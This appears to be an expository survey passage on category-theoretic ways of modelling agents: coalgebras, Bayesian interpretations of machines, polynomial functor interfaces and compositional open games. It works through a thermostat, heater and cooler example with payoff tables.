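Suppose Ida controls the heater and Joe controls the cooler. Ida has a single type, which assigns probability 0.6 to Joe being of his first type and running the cooler, and 0.4 to him being of his second type and leaving it off. If Joe is of his first type, he is 90% sure that Ida will heat the room, and if he is of his second type, he is 10% sure. Ida therefore thinks it 60% likely that Joe is 90% sure she will heat it. Since she has only one type, Joe knows that she thinks this, she knows that he knows, and so on, which means three types are enough to specify an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

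Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, credit Lawrence Moss and Ignacio Viglizzo with first treating such type spaces as coalgebras. Moss and Viglizzo showed that the universal type space, which contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, is the final coalgebra. Galeazzi and Marti proved that a final coalgebra still exists if types describe choices instead of probabilities. Their result covers players whose choices no ranking can represent. In their example, a player minimises the largest expected regret, and three of four options tie at 3. If one of the three becomes unavailable, the regret of one of the remaining two falls to 1.5 while the other's stays at 3, so they no longer tie.

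### Reading a state as a belief

Type spaces have beliefs built in, whereas the states of a Moore machine are only labels. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, asked when an observer can consistently treat such states as beliefs. The observer chooses a set of hidden states and a model of how they change and produce the machine's inputs. An interpretation map ψ then assigns each machine state *y* a probability distribution over the hidden states. Let *P*ᵧ(*h*, *s*) be the probability, given the belief in state *y* and the model, that the next hidden state is *h* and the next input is *s*. The map is consistent if, whenever input *s* can take the machine from *y* to *y*′,

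*P*ᵧ(*h*, *s*) = *P*ᵧ(*s*) × ψ(*h* | *y*′).

The belief in the new state must be the one Bayes' rule gives when the old belief is updated on the input. If the old belief ruled out the input, the new belief can be anything.

For the thermostat, the hidden state is the room's temperature. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) let the machine's actions affect the hidden state, as the heater does here. If the model has a perfect sensor, the observer can interpret *on* as certainty that the room is cold and *off* as certainty that it is warm. Each sensor reading produces the belief that Bayes' rule requires, so the interpretation is consistent.

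Now suppose that, in the model, the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. After a cold reading, the probability that the room is really cold should be 0.5 if the heater was on and 0.97 if it was off. But the thermostat ends up in the state *on* either way, and one state cannot represent both beliefs. A thermostat that stored its last two readings but acted only on the latest would pass the test, because the earlier reading shows whether the heater was on. This thermostat is bisimilar to the original, so bisimilar machines can differ in what an observer can consistently say they believe.

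The condition does not depend on the machine's real surroundings. If someone wires the thermostat to an air conditioner, the observer can still say that it believes it is controlling a heater, which is consistent but wrong. The condition is also sensitive to rare errors. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every input can take every state to any state, including itself, all the states must stand for the same belief. A thermostat whose switch ended up in the wrong position once in a million readings would therefore have no informative interpretation. They suggest that approximate reasoning would need its own consistency condition.

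### Adding a goal

Biehl and Virgo add goals to the interpretation by having the observer also choose a reward for each combination of hidden state and action, and a discount on later rewards. The machine does not need to receive these rewards. It solves the resulting decision problem if its interpretation is consistent and its output in every state is the best action given the belief the interpretation assigns to that state. Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the problem together an agent.

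The thermostat qualifies as an agent under Biehl and Virgo's definition in more than one way. With the true model of the room, a reward for warmth with a penalty for fuel use would not single out the thermostat's rule, just as in the influence diagram. A reward that penalises both heating a warm room and failing to heat a cold one would. The observer can also keep the simpler reward and change the model to one in which a warm room usually stays warm without heating. The thermostat is then interpreted as saving fuel sensibly, given a false belief about the room. Kenton and colleagues classified the finished thermostat as a non-agent because its rule would not change if the heater's effects did. Biehl and Virgo's definition does not depend on how the device came about or how it might have been different.

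McGregor and colleagues show that having a goal in this sense requires little. They describe a system only by its behaviour, as an element of a final coalgebra, and pair it with an environment in which a success may occur. They prove that a behaviour is the unique best way to achieve success in some environment exactly when it involves no randomness. The thermostat meets this condition, but so does a heater that is stuck on. In general, many different goals fit the same behaviour.

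In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version for systems without randomness. They call a regulator good if the system can stay within a set of acceptable states forever. A belief here is the set of environment states that the regulator has not ruled out. They prove that a regulator is good exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

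Suppose the room will be warm at the next step exactly when the heater is on. The thermostat then makes the room alternate between cold and warm, so it is not a good regulator of warmth. A heater jammed on is a good regulator, because a warm room stays warm. Its one state stands for the unchanging belief that the room is warm. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop as a similar example. They accept that such models are trivial, and conclude that designing a regulator does not require building a model first.

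### Does it matter what is inside?

By the supply test, a coalgebra requires a set of states and a type of behaviour, but no goals. The form of a Moore machine doesn't show whether it is an agent or an environment. By the expression test, the user can ask what follows any list of inputs, but can ask what would happen if someone held the heater on only if that is one of the inputs or the modeller writes a new machine. By the sameness test, bisimilar machines are equivalent even if they differ internally.

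Treating bisimilar agents as the same has a good defence. If two thermostats are bisimilar, an owner can replace one with the other in any room without changing what the room does. A theory that treated them as different agents would also have to distinguish two copies of a program that differ only in how they store an unused number. The comparison ignores internal state but covers every finite list of inputs, so a thermostat that stops working after a million readings is not bisimilar to a normal one, even if nobody ever runs it for that long.

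One reason to look at an agent's internal state as well as its behaviour is that agents have limited memories. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether the first has gone by. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, but tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. Someone who saw only the driver's behaviour might find the coin irrational, because it is the best strategy only among those that need no memory. To explain why the driver uses it, we have to specify a limit on what the driver can store. McGregor and colleagues use a problem of this kind to show that random behaviour can be uniquely best under such a limit. They also show that, with limited memory, a strategy that is best at the start may not be best later. For example, a driver who has passed the first exit would do better to turn off for certain.

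Another reason is that people sometimes act directly on a system's internal state. If an electrician connects an alarm to the counting thermostat's record of odd and even readings, the two thermostats are no longer interchangeable. Beliefs also depend on internal state, as the thermostat with two stored readings shows. A defender of coalgebras can answer that the modeller should treat any internal state that matters as an output, so that the machines are no longer bisimilar. This is easy for a thermostat with a wiring diagram, but much harder for a system that nobody understands well enough to say which internal states matter.

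## How do polynomial functors describe an agent's interface?

A Moore machine can receive the same inputs whatever its output, but in many systems the possible inputs depend on the output. A coin jar can take a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter when its slot is open, and nothing when the slot is closed. Niu and Spivak (2024), in *Polynomial Functors*, write the jar's interface as *y*⁴ + 1. Each term stands for an output, and its exponent is the number of inputs the system can receive while it shows that output. The 1 is *y*⁰, which stands for the closed slot.

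The thermostat shows "on" or "off", and in either case it can then receive "cold" or "warm". It has two outputs with two inputs each, so its interface is 2*y*². If the thermostat can also be unplugged, and then reads nothing, its interface is 2*y*² + *y*. The last term has one input, a tick of the clock, because time still passes for an unplugged thermostat. With no input, it would have no next step.

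While the thermostat shows "on", this interface lets it receive only "cold" or "warm", so a person can't unplug it. It can lose power only as a result of its own state and readings, for example when a built-in timer runs out. To let a person unplug it and plug it back in, the modeller has to add one input for each output, which gives 2*y*³ + *y*².

The available inputs depend on the output, not on the hidden state. Niu and Spivak defend this by arguing that if the ways of acting on a system change, someone outside should be able to notice, so the output must have changed too. A thermostat that still shows "on" after its sensor wire has come loose therefore keeps its two inputs, "cold" and "warm", and the modeller has to give it a state in which neither has any effect.

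### Maps and products

A map from one polynomial to another sends each output of the first to an output of the second. For each output of the first, it also sends every input that the second accepts at the corresponding output back to an input that the first accepts. Such a map is a kind of lens.

Suppose someone mounts the thermostat behind a wall panel that is lit when the thermostat has power and dark when it doesn't. A lit panel accepts a temperature in degrees. The forward part of the map sends "on" and "off" to "lit", and "unplugged" to "dark". The backward part turns degrees into "cold" or "warm", and it can use different cut-offs for "on" and "off". If the cut-off is 19 degrees while the heater is on and 17 while it is off, a temperature of 18 counts as cold when the heater is on and warm when it is off, so the heater stays as it is. The panel therefore prevents constant switching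 without any state of its own.

The notation also makes maps easy to count. An output with two inputs can map into 2*y*² + *y* in 2 × 2² + 2 = 10 ways, which is the value of the polynomial at *y* = 2. An output with one input can map into it in 3 ways, so there are 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 maps from 2*y*² + *y* to itself.

The parallel product, written ⊗, combines two interfaces into one whose outputs are pairs of outputs and whose inputs are pairs of inputs. The room shows "cold" or "warm" and receives "on" or "off", so its interface is also 2*y*². The parallel product of the two interfaces is 2*y*² ⊗ 2*y*² = 4*y*⁴.

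The composition product, written ◁, puts one interface after another by substituting the second polynomial for *y* in the first. For two successive steps of the thermostat, this gives 2(2*y*²)² = 8*y*⁴. Each of the eight outputs is a plan with one setting to show now, one to show next after a cold reading, and one to show next after a warm reading. The four inputs are the possible pairs of readings. The parallel product has only four outputs because neither system can adjust its output to what the other has just received.

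### Wiring the thermostat to the room

A wiring diagram shows systems as boxes inside a larger box, with wires that carry outputs to inputs. Mathematically, it is a map from the parallel product of the inner interfaces to the interface of the outer box. To close the system off from the outside, the modeller gives the outer box the interface *y*, which has only one possible output and one possible input and so carries no information.

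A map from 4*y*⁴ to *y* chooses a pair of inputs for each of the four pairs of outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 such maps. Plain wires can only pass a signal on, copy it or drop it. The thermostat accepts only temperatures and the room accepts only settings, so only one of the 256 maps consists of plain wires. It sends the temperature to the thermostat and the setting to the room.

Another of the 256 maps reverses the setting, so that the room receives "off" when the thermostat shows "on". This is one way to represent Levine's miswired thermostat, and it changes only the map between the device and the room.

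Interfaces and wires do nothing until the modeller adds states. A system with interface *p* is a coalgebra *S* → *p*(*S*), where *p*(*S*) is what results from putting the set of states in place of *y*. Each state determines an output and, for each input that this output accepts, a next state. Suppose the room is deterministic, so that it is warm at the next step exactly when it receives "on". Starting with the heater off and the room cold, the closed system runs like this:

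| Step | Thermostat shows | Room shows | Thermostat receives | Room receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | cold | cold | off |
| 2 | on | cold | cold | on |
| 3 | on | warm | warm | on |
| 4 | off | warm | warm | off |
| 5 | off | cold | cold | off |

The room is cold for two steps and then warm for two. In the original example, the thermostat reacted within the same step, which would make this room alternate between cold and warm at every step. Here it reacts later because both systems show their outputs before either receives an input.

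A modeller can remove the delay by treating the thermostat as wiring. The thermostat's rule is then a map from 2*y*² to *y*, which chooses an input for each of the room's outputs, "on" for "cold" and "off" for "warm". Applying this map closes off the room without a second box, and the room alternates between "cold" and "warm" at every step. But the thermostat no longer has its own interface in the diagram. The formalism lets the modeller treat a device without memory either as a box or as part of the wiring between boxes.

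### Chance and continuous time

The real room is warm at the next step with probability 0.9 or 0.2, but a coalgebra *S* → *p*(*S*) gives exactly one next state for each input. *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* (Smithe, 2022) instead uses maps *S* → *p*(*P*(*S*)), where *P*(*S*) is the set of probability distributions over states. The room's state still determines the temperature it shows, but each heater setting now leads to a distribution over next states.

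With the delayed thermostat, the room is still warm on about 53% of steps in the long run, but the probability that a warm step is followed by another rises from 0.2 in the original example to 0.53. The heater's current setting now reflects the temperature one step earlier.

In Smithe's version, the next state can be random, but the current state must determine the current output. Boiler A, which tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to run, doesn't fit because its state doesn't determine whether it runs. The modeller has to use boiler B instead, which tosses its coin the evening before and records the result in its state.

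The modeller can also keep the room deterministic and supply the randomness from outside. The room then receives both a heater setting and the kind of spell (mild, ordinary or harsh), so its interface is 2*y*⁶. Connecting the room to the thermostat gives an outer box with interface *y*³ instead of *y*, because the box still takes the spell as input. Whether the room and thermostat form a closed system therefore depends on whether the modeller places the randomness inside the room or outside it.

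For continuous time, Smithe's systems take a duration as well as a state and an input. Running the system for ten minutes and then for five must give the same result as running it for fifteen. So that the inputs are comparable, Smithe requires this for every fixed rule that assigns an input to each output. A differential equation for a room losing heat to the street gives such a system. If time comes in whole steps, the update for one step determines the update for any number of steps.

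Smithe's motivation comes from neuroscience. In predictive coding, a theory of how the brain processes sensory input, some neurons represent a prediction of the incoming signal and others the prediction's error. Theorists stack these circuits into hierarchies, and signals run in both directions because predictions pass down and errors pass up. Smithe points out that theorists typically derive the equations for each hierarchy from scratch. Smithe's thesis constructs functors from statistical models to dynamical systems on polynomial interfaces, so that the equations for a hierarchy follow from those for its layers.

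### What the interface settles in advance

A modeller who uses polynomials must specify the interface, meaning every output and the inputs that go with it, before the states. The labels on outputs and inputs matter for wiring, since a temperature can't go into an input that expects a setting, but they don't affect whether two polynomials are the same. In Niu and Spivak's example, a wedding menu with three dishes and a text editor's menu of cut, copy and paste are both *y*³. By this standard, the thermostat and the room have the same interface. Two systems that share an interface count as equivalent if they are bisimilar, as with other coalgebras.

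Wiring can change as a system runs. In one of Niu and Spivak's examples, a company's output determines which of two suppliers it receives goods from. In another, two connected objects pass forces to each other until the total reaches 100, when the connection snaps. After that, each object outputs "snapped" and receives only forces from outside. Although the wiring changes, "snapped" was among each object's possible outputs from the start.

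*Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (Spivak, 2026) relaxes this with polynomial trees. After each round, the output and input together determine the polynomial for the next round. For example, a client of a server can at first only log in or quit. If the login succeeds, the client gets a new interface, with which it can send queries, change data or log out. A modeller could add all these possibilities in one polynomial, but that polynomial would also allow a client to send queries before logging in. Similarly, 2*y*² + *y* allows a thermostat to regain power, whereas a tree can rule this out.

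The tree must still contain every interface that could arise. If the owner later connects the thermostat to the internet, its new inputs must already be in the tree, or the modeller has to start again. This restriction is mild for a communication protocol, which somebody designed, but more serious for an agent that builds itself new sensors.

### Systems that share a variable

Every wire in these diagrams has a direction, but the connections between Sophie Libkind's resource sharers do not. A resource sharer is a system that exposes some of its variables, and a modeller joins two of them by declaring that a variable of one is the same as a variable of the other. When time is continuous, the shared variable's rate of change is the sum of the two systems' contributions. If a heater raises a room's temperature by three degrees an hour and a cooler lowers it by two, the room warms by one degree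 an hour in the joined system.

This is convenient for the two engineers who modelled the heater and the cooler separately, because neither has to redesign the room. But it assumes that the two machines' physical effects add, and adding them gave the wrong probability in the running example. With polynomials, the engineers would have to describe the room as a box that receives both settings, with interface 2*y*⁴, and supply the right probability themselves.

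*Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) draws a similar contrast with bond graphs, diagrams of physical systems in which each connection carries two quantities whose product is power. Bond graphs do not specify which side of a connection is the cause, and some describe no possible evolution over time. Spivak's diagrams always describe a system that can run. In exchange, they cannot express a perfect constraint, so a rigid rod between two carts has to be modeled as a very stiff spring. Directed wires suit an agent with distinct sensors and motors, but they are more awkward for two people carrying a table, since each pushes and feels the other push through the same piece of wood.

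### Where are the goals?

One objection is that polynomials describe any interacting system, including the room, and don't represent what an agent wants. Reward can be added as another input, but a system that receives reward need not pursue it. In an exercise by Niu and Spivak, a robot on a grid receives a number as a reward along with each instruction to move. The robot keeps a list of its rewards, but they don't affect where it goes, because it always follows the instructions.

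An interface can also encode a goal if failure leaves the agent with nothing to do. Spivak models chess as a polynomial tree in which White's legal moves are the outputs and Black's replies are the inputs. A strategy that always gives White a legal move is a map into this tree, and it exists exactly when Black can't force a position in which White has none. This method can express the goal of staying in the game, but it does not rank one way of surviving above another.

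Spivak's paper on learning and mechanics adds a potential, a function that assigns a number to each combination of a diagram's parameters, the outputs of its inner boxes and the inputs of its outer box. The potential is the energy in a mechanical system and the error to reduce in a learning system. Spivak writes that "Your inputs are what your interior can have preferences over". Likewise, a system's surroundings can have preferences over its outputs. For example, something inside the thermostat might favour one reading over another, while the household might favour "off" to save fuel. The potential gives these preferences a definite place in the diagram, but a weight on a spring has a potential too, so having one doesn't distinguish agents from other systems.

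Beliefs are easier to accommodate. The thermostat's surroundings at any moment can be described by the reading it would receive for each setting it might show. The four possibilities are cold either way, warm either way, warm only if the heater is on, and warm only if it is off. Niu and Spivak combine such possibilities into a separate interface, here 4*y*², and suggest that a robot's state could include a guess about which one holds, though the formalism doesn't require this.

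The best defence against the objection is that a theory of interfaces doesn't have to be a theory of goals. Describing Levine's example takes a language that separates the device, the wiring and the room, and polynomials provide one. Anyone who wants to call the chilled room a failure needs a standard of success from outside that language.

### What recent uses have shown

Spivak's paper on learning and mechanics proves that one construction covers both subjects. For a neural network, the construction gives gradient descent, the usual training method, with error signals running along the backward part of a lens. For particles joined by springs, it gives the wave equation if each particle stores its position and momentum, and the heat equation if it stores only its position. These equations were already well known, but the paper adds a theorem that the behaviour of a whole system follows from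 that of its parts, and a recipe for turning each diagram into a runnable program.

The work on polynomial trees is at an earlier stage. Its main application is an image generator that moves to a higher resolution when its error signals become small. Existing generators increase resolution on a fixed schedule. Spivak suggests the new rule could save computation, but calls the example speculative and has not implemented it.

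*Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) uses polynomials as interfaces for programs, in a logic whose proofs a computer can check. A proof about one component shows that if another component meets its interface, then the combination meets a further interface. The maps let someone verify a large program piece by piece.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) is the use closest to AI agents. It gives language-model agents and genes the same kind of polynomial interface, though Banu says the match is between interfaces, not mechanisms. The resulting rules reject connections between agents whose types do not fit. Banu also proves limits on how many errors get through when one agent checks another, allowing for agents that make the same mistakes. This allowance matters because two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will both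 miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% if they are not.

Four further theorems concern how errors and delays grow as teams of agents get larger, and Banu finds their qualitative predictions consistent with published benchmarks. The accompanying software has 1,813 tests, which show that the design can run. Correct types do not guarantee that the combined agents behave well, so Banu treats the quality of their behaviour as something to measure. Banu reports that joining components did no harm in benchmarks, with one exception.

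## Where are the players in an open game?

Polynomial functors describe what a system can send and receive, but they don't provide a standard for judging whether its behaviour is a success. Open games include that standard in their pieces. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) wanted to build large games out of small ones, as programmers do with software. There was reason to doubt that this could work, because the best choice for a whole is not always made up of the best choices for its parts. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet a single agent making both choices would cooperate twice.

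### The four parts

An open game has an interface of four sets: the observations *X* it can receive, the moves *Y* it can make, the payoffs *R* that can come back to it, and the values *S* that it can pass back to whatever came before. It then has four parts:

- a set of strategies, Σ;
- a play function, Σ × *X* → *Y*, which gives the move for each strategy and observation;
- a coplay function, Σ × *X* × *R* → *S*, which gives what the game passes back when a payoff arrives;
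- a best-response relation for each context, which specifies which strategies are best responses to which.

The context is a pair (*x*, *k*) representing everything outside the game. The observation *x* summarizes the past, and the function *k* from moves to payoffs summarizes the future, including any other games in it. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium in a context if it is a best response to itself, which for ordinary players means nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. For each strategy, play and coplay together form a lens, like the map between the thermostat and its wall panel.

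The simplest open game with a real choice is a single decision by someone who maximises a number. Suppose the thermostat makes such a decision, and its payoff is the probability that the room is warm next, with *k*(on) = 0.9 and *k*(off) = 0.2. A strategy assigns a setting to each of the two readings, so there are four strategies. The thermostat's actual rule turns the heater on when the reading is "cold" and off when it is "warm". Since "on" has the higher payoff, the rule is an equilibrium only when the reading is "cold". Whether a strategy is an equilibrium depends only on the setting it assigns to the reading that occurs, so "always on" is also an equilibrium when the reading is "cold".

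A modeller who doesn't want to treat the thermostat as choosing anything can write it as a function. A function is an open game with one strategy, which is an equilibrium in every context. Open games of this kind are zero-player games, and the room is usually modelled as one.

### In sequence and side by side

Sequential composition sends the first game's moves to the second game as observations, and the second game's coplay sends payoffs back to the first. For example, suppose a fuel meter stands between the heater's switch and the room. Going forward, it passes the setting on. Going backward, it subtracts 0.6 from the payoff if the heater is on. The person at the switch then faces a new payoff function,

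*k*′(*y*) = coplay(*y*, *k*(play(*y*))),

which is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for "on" and 0.2 for "off", so the heater still runs. If the second game contains decisions of its own, the formula holds their strategies fixed. The combined game is in equilibrium when the first game is in equilibrium given *k*′ and the second is in equilibrium given the move it observes.

Parallel composition puts two games side by side, so that moves and payoffs become pairs. Hedges and Lewis (2018), in *Towards Functorial Language-Games*, which uses open games as the meanings of words, write out the equilibrium condition for two maximisers. A pair (*x*, *y*) is an equilibrium if

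*k*(*x*, *y*)₁ ≥ *k*(*x*′, *y*)₁ for every *x*′, and *k*(*x*, *y*)₂ ≥ *k*(*x*, *y*′)₂ for every *y*′.

Now let the heater and the cooler be two decisions without a meter. The heater's payoff is the probability that the room is warm next, and the cooler's is the probability that it is cold:

| Heater's payoff, cooler's payoff | Cooler off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 |
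| Heater off | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.95 |

Running raises the heater's payoff from 0.2 to 0.9 if the cooler is off, and from 0.05 to 0.6 if it is on. Running raises the cooler's payoff from 0.8 to 0.95 if the heater is off, and from 0.1 to 0.4 if it is on. Running is therefore each machine's best response, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to run. The room is then warm with probability 0.6. Ghani and colleagues prove in general that decisions placed side by side have the same equilibria as the ordinary game in which everyone moves at once.

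### What the parts settle

The number 0.6 belongs to the context rather than to either decision, so the two engineers who modelled the machines separately still have to get it from somewhere. But they can find the equilibrium without knowing it exactly. If *v* is the probability of warmth with both machines on, the heater runs alongside the cooler when *v* is above 0.05, and the cooler runs alongside the heater when *v* is below 0.9. The engineers' guesses, 0.75 and 0.65, are both in this range, so both engineers correctly predict that both machines run and are wrong only about the temperature.

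But knowing what a part does in one context is not enough. With the fuel meter back on the heater, an engineer who tests the heater with the cooler off finds that it runs, because running gives a payoff of 0.3 and staying off gives 0.2. With the cooler on, running gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and staying off gives 0.05. Since the cooler always runs, the heater stays off, and the room is warm with probability 0.05.

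The composition rules therefore need each part's best responses in every context. *The algebra of predicting agents* (Bolt, Hedges and Winschel, 2018) shows that two games that behave alike in every equilibrium can't always be treated as the same, because swapping one for the other inside a larger game can change the larger game's equilibria.

Suppose a switch controls a heater through either a wire or a clerk. The wire passes on the setting. The clerk writes down a setting without looking at the switch, and wants only for it to match the switch. In equilibrium it does match, so the heater receives the same setting either way. Now suppose the person at the switch wants warmth. With the wire, moving the switch from off to on raises the chance of warmth from 0.2 to 0.9, so "off" is not an equilibrium. With the clerk, the rule for sequential composition holds the clerk's note fixed while the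 person considers moving the switch. If both have chosen "off", moving the switch alone doesn't change the chance of warmth, and changing the note alone makes it wrong, so "off" is an equilibrium even though the person wants warmth.

### Decisions without owners

The four parts of an open game do not specify how many players it has. Ghani and colleagues compare the prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs filled in, to a game in which one player picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives that number. Each game has four possibilities, which are pairs of strategies in the first and single strategies in the second, and in each game one of the four (both defect, or pick 4) is the best response to everything. The two games therefore count as the same under their definition. They call this a technical consequence of how they identify games, and note that a richer structure avoids it by keeping track of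 how strategies are relabelled. But the relabelling still matches the two games exactly, so the number of players cannot be worked out from the four parts alone.

The number of players can change the outcome. If the meter is replaced with a charge of 0.1 for running each machine, and Ida controls the heater and Joe the cooler, both machines run, because every gain in the table is larger than 0.1. If Ida controlled both and wanted the largest total payoff, she would switch both off, because the chances of warm and cold always add up to 1 and running a machine only lowers the total. The room would then be warm with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6, although the two decisions and their payoffs are the same.

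In open games, as Jørgensen and colleagues found in causal models, sharing a payoff does not turn two players into one. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-player example in which the first and third players always receive the same reward. One of the game's equilibria disappears if a single player makes both the first and third players' decisions and can switch both at once.

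Capucci and colleagues needed players to represent ordinary game trees, so they split an open game into two layers. The lower layer, the arena, is a lens with extra connections on top, through which strategies come in and rewards go out. It determines who observes what and which moves bring which rewards. The upper layer contains the players. Each player has a selection function, which takes the reward each option would bring and returns the options the player finds acceptable. For a maximiser, these are the options with the highest reward.

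To give Ida both machines, the modeller regroups the connections so that both strategies come from her and both rewards go to her. A further lens can add up the rewards before she sees them. Another copies one choice to several places, for a player who can't tell two situations apart, like the driver at the identical exits. Players can also vote on which arena to enter, with a default if there is no majority.

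Unlike arenas, preferences do not compose freely. Putting Ida's and Joe's selection functions side by side gives the pairs of choices in which each player is satisfied with their own choice, given the other's. A single player making both choices might pick different pairs. Capucci and colleagues therefore recommend building the whole arena first, then assigning decisions to players, and adding preferences last.

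### Feedback inside the game

*Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (Capucci, 2023) criticised this design. In the general theory behind it, an agent is a system connected to the top of the arena, but the selection functions there were only labels that an analyst consulted after closing the game and working out its payoffs. By that definition, Capucci wrote, open games with agency "have no agents!" Coplay also did little, since in practice it often passed payoffs back unchanged or discarded them.

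Capucci's remedy is to pass back a whole payoff function instead of a single payoff. The players' reasoning about what would happen if they played differently then becomes part of the game's own workings. Capucci calls this "diegetic", a term from the study of narrative for things that belong to the story's own world, such as dialogue, as opposed to a voiceover.

In the example without running costs, suppose both machines are off. From the payoff table, the arena gives Ida the heater's payoffs with the cooler off, 0.9 for "on" and 0.2 for "off". It gives Joe the cooler's payoffs with the heater off, 0.95 for "on" and 0.8 for "off". Each selects "on". The whole game is a function from the players' current strategies to their possible next ones, and it takes "both off" to "both on" and "both on" to itself. Capucci proves that the Nash equilibria of a game in which everyone moves at once are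 exactly the strategies that this function can return unchanged.

A coalition is easier to break up than to form because the full table determines each player's slice, but the two slices together don't determine the table. Capucci adds that members of a new coalition must agree on how to share its payoffs, and there is no standard way to do this. Capucci also points out a fault in the simple version of the theory. That version fixes one type of payoff for every game, so all players see everybody's payoffs, and games with different numbers of players are hard to join.

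### Learning and control

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) proposes categorical cybernetics as a general theory of processes that exchange information in both directions with an environment and with a controller. In a game, the players are the controller. In a neural network, the controller is the training method, which supplies the network's weights and receives suggested changes to them.

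Capucci and colleagues give the example of two networks with opposite goals, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that scores how realistic they look. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once to score generated images and once to score real ones, but the two appearances are one player because they use copies of the same weights. They apply the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma. With two separate maximisers above the arena, the only solution is for both to defect. With one maximiser of the total payoff, both decisions are "cooperate", although the arena has not changed. Capucci and colleagues therefore treat agency as a property of the model of a system rather than of the system itself.

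*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) extended the approach to systems that learn from reward. Suppose the heater is always on, each warm step brings a reward of 1, and a reward one step later counts half as much. A learner can estimate the long-run value *V* of this policy by repeated updates, each with two parts. The forward part takes the present temperature to the next one and a reward. The backward part takes an estimate of the next temperature's value and returns the reward plus half that estimate. Starting from 0, the average estimates are 0.9, 1.35, 1.575, approaching 1.8. Joining this two-part process to any estimate gives a better estimate, so improving an estimate is a case of composition.

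The learner's other task is to switch to the action with the highest estimated value. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that this step does not fit the same form. The backward part of a lens can use the future only once, for the move that actually occurs, but picking the best action requires using it for every action. Capucci faced a similar limit in games, and passing back whole payoff functions was a way around it.

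Their diagrams do show a difference between two standard learning methods. SARSA updates its estimates using the next action the agent takes, so its diagram contains two copies of the agent with one policy between them. Q-learning uses the best next action according to its own table, whether or not the agent takes it. Its diagram has a second policy that never acts on the environment, so a decision in such a diagram may be only simulated.

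### Chance, near-misses and software

The first open games allowed only pure strategies, in which players don't randomise, so some games had no equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always has a reason to switch. *Bayesian open games* (2019), by Joe Bolt, Jules Hedges and Philipp Zahn, extended the theory to players with incomplete information.

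Suppose the heater has the 0.6 fuel charge again, the cooler is off, and Ida receives a forecast of whether the next spell of weather will be harsh. In a harsh spell the heater can't warm the room. Otherwise it raises the chance of warmth from 0.22 to 1, so she should run it unless the forecast is harsh. The spell affects both what she observes and the result of her move. A context made up of a random observation and a separate payoff function would lose that link, so the game needs a richer kind of context. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto describe this context as a process with a hole into which the game fits. Hidden facts can pass around the hole from the past to the future.

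*A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) extends approximate solutions from selection functions to open games. In an approximate equilibrium, nobody can gain more than a small fixed amount by switching. When the heater carries the fuel charge and the cooler is running, Ida loses only 0.05 by running the heater too, so running both machines is an approximate equilibrium if the fixed amount is at least 0.05. The paper treats open games as better suited to moves in sequence because the later game computes the earlier one's payoffs, as the fuel meter does, so nobody has to supply them from outside.

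Calculating equilibria by hand is slow and error-prone for all but trivial games, and Ghani and colleagues developed the definitions alongside a prototype in the programming language Haskell. A later package by Hedges, Zahn and two other programmers is public. Finding even approximate equilibria is hard for games in general, but the known results don't consider how a game is built from smaller parts. The original paper suggests that an algorithm could use this structure to solve a game faster, though it gives no algorithm or evidence of a speed-up.

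### What the pieces take for granted

A modeller who uses open games has to say what counts as a good response for every piece. They must treat a device either as a decision with a standard of success or as a function without one, whereas a coalgebra or a polynomial can describe the device before anyone decides whether it has a goal.

Payoffs also run backward. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains the backward wires as reasoning about how the environment might react, which flows from the future to the present. The modeller can bend a forward wire into a backward one, so that the room's temperature becomes a player's payoff. No zero-player piece bends a backward wire into a forward one, because this would let a player observe a future payoff before moving. The nearest substitute is a player who tries to predict that payoff, like the clerk.

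The context stays fixed while a player deliberates. If Joe's strategy is "cool only if the heater is on", Ida can take that reaction into account, but not the possibility that Joe might have adopted a different strategy if she had changed hers.

Finally, a lens runs forward and backward once and keeps no state for the next round. To repeat the process, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto add a set of states, a starting state and a rule for starting each new round from the last. The room's temperature and the learner's table of estimates both need to be carried between rounds in this way. Repetition can change which strategies are rational. For example, cooperation becomes possible in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 2016 paper left such games to later work. Topos Institute's *A dynamic monoidal category for strategic games* (2022) describes a related model in which players update their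 strategies in response to their payoffs.

### Is the rationality real?

A selection function need not maximise anything, so the formalism can accommodate the objection an economist might raise that people rarely find the best response. Ghani and colleagues model a player who wants to choose whatever the other player chooses, and two such players reproduce an ordinary coordination game without numerical payoffs.

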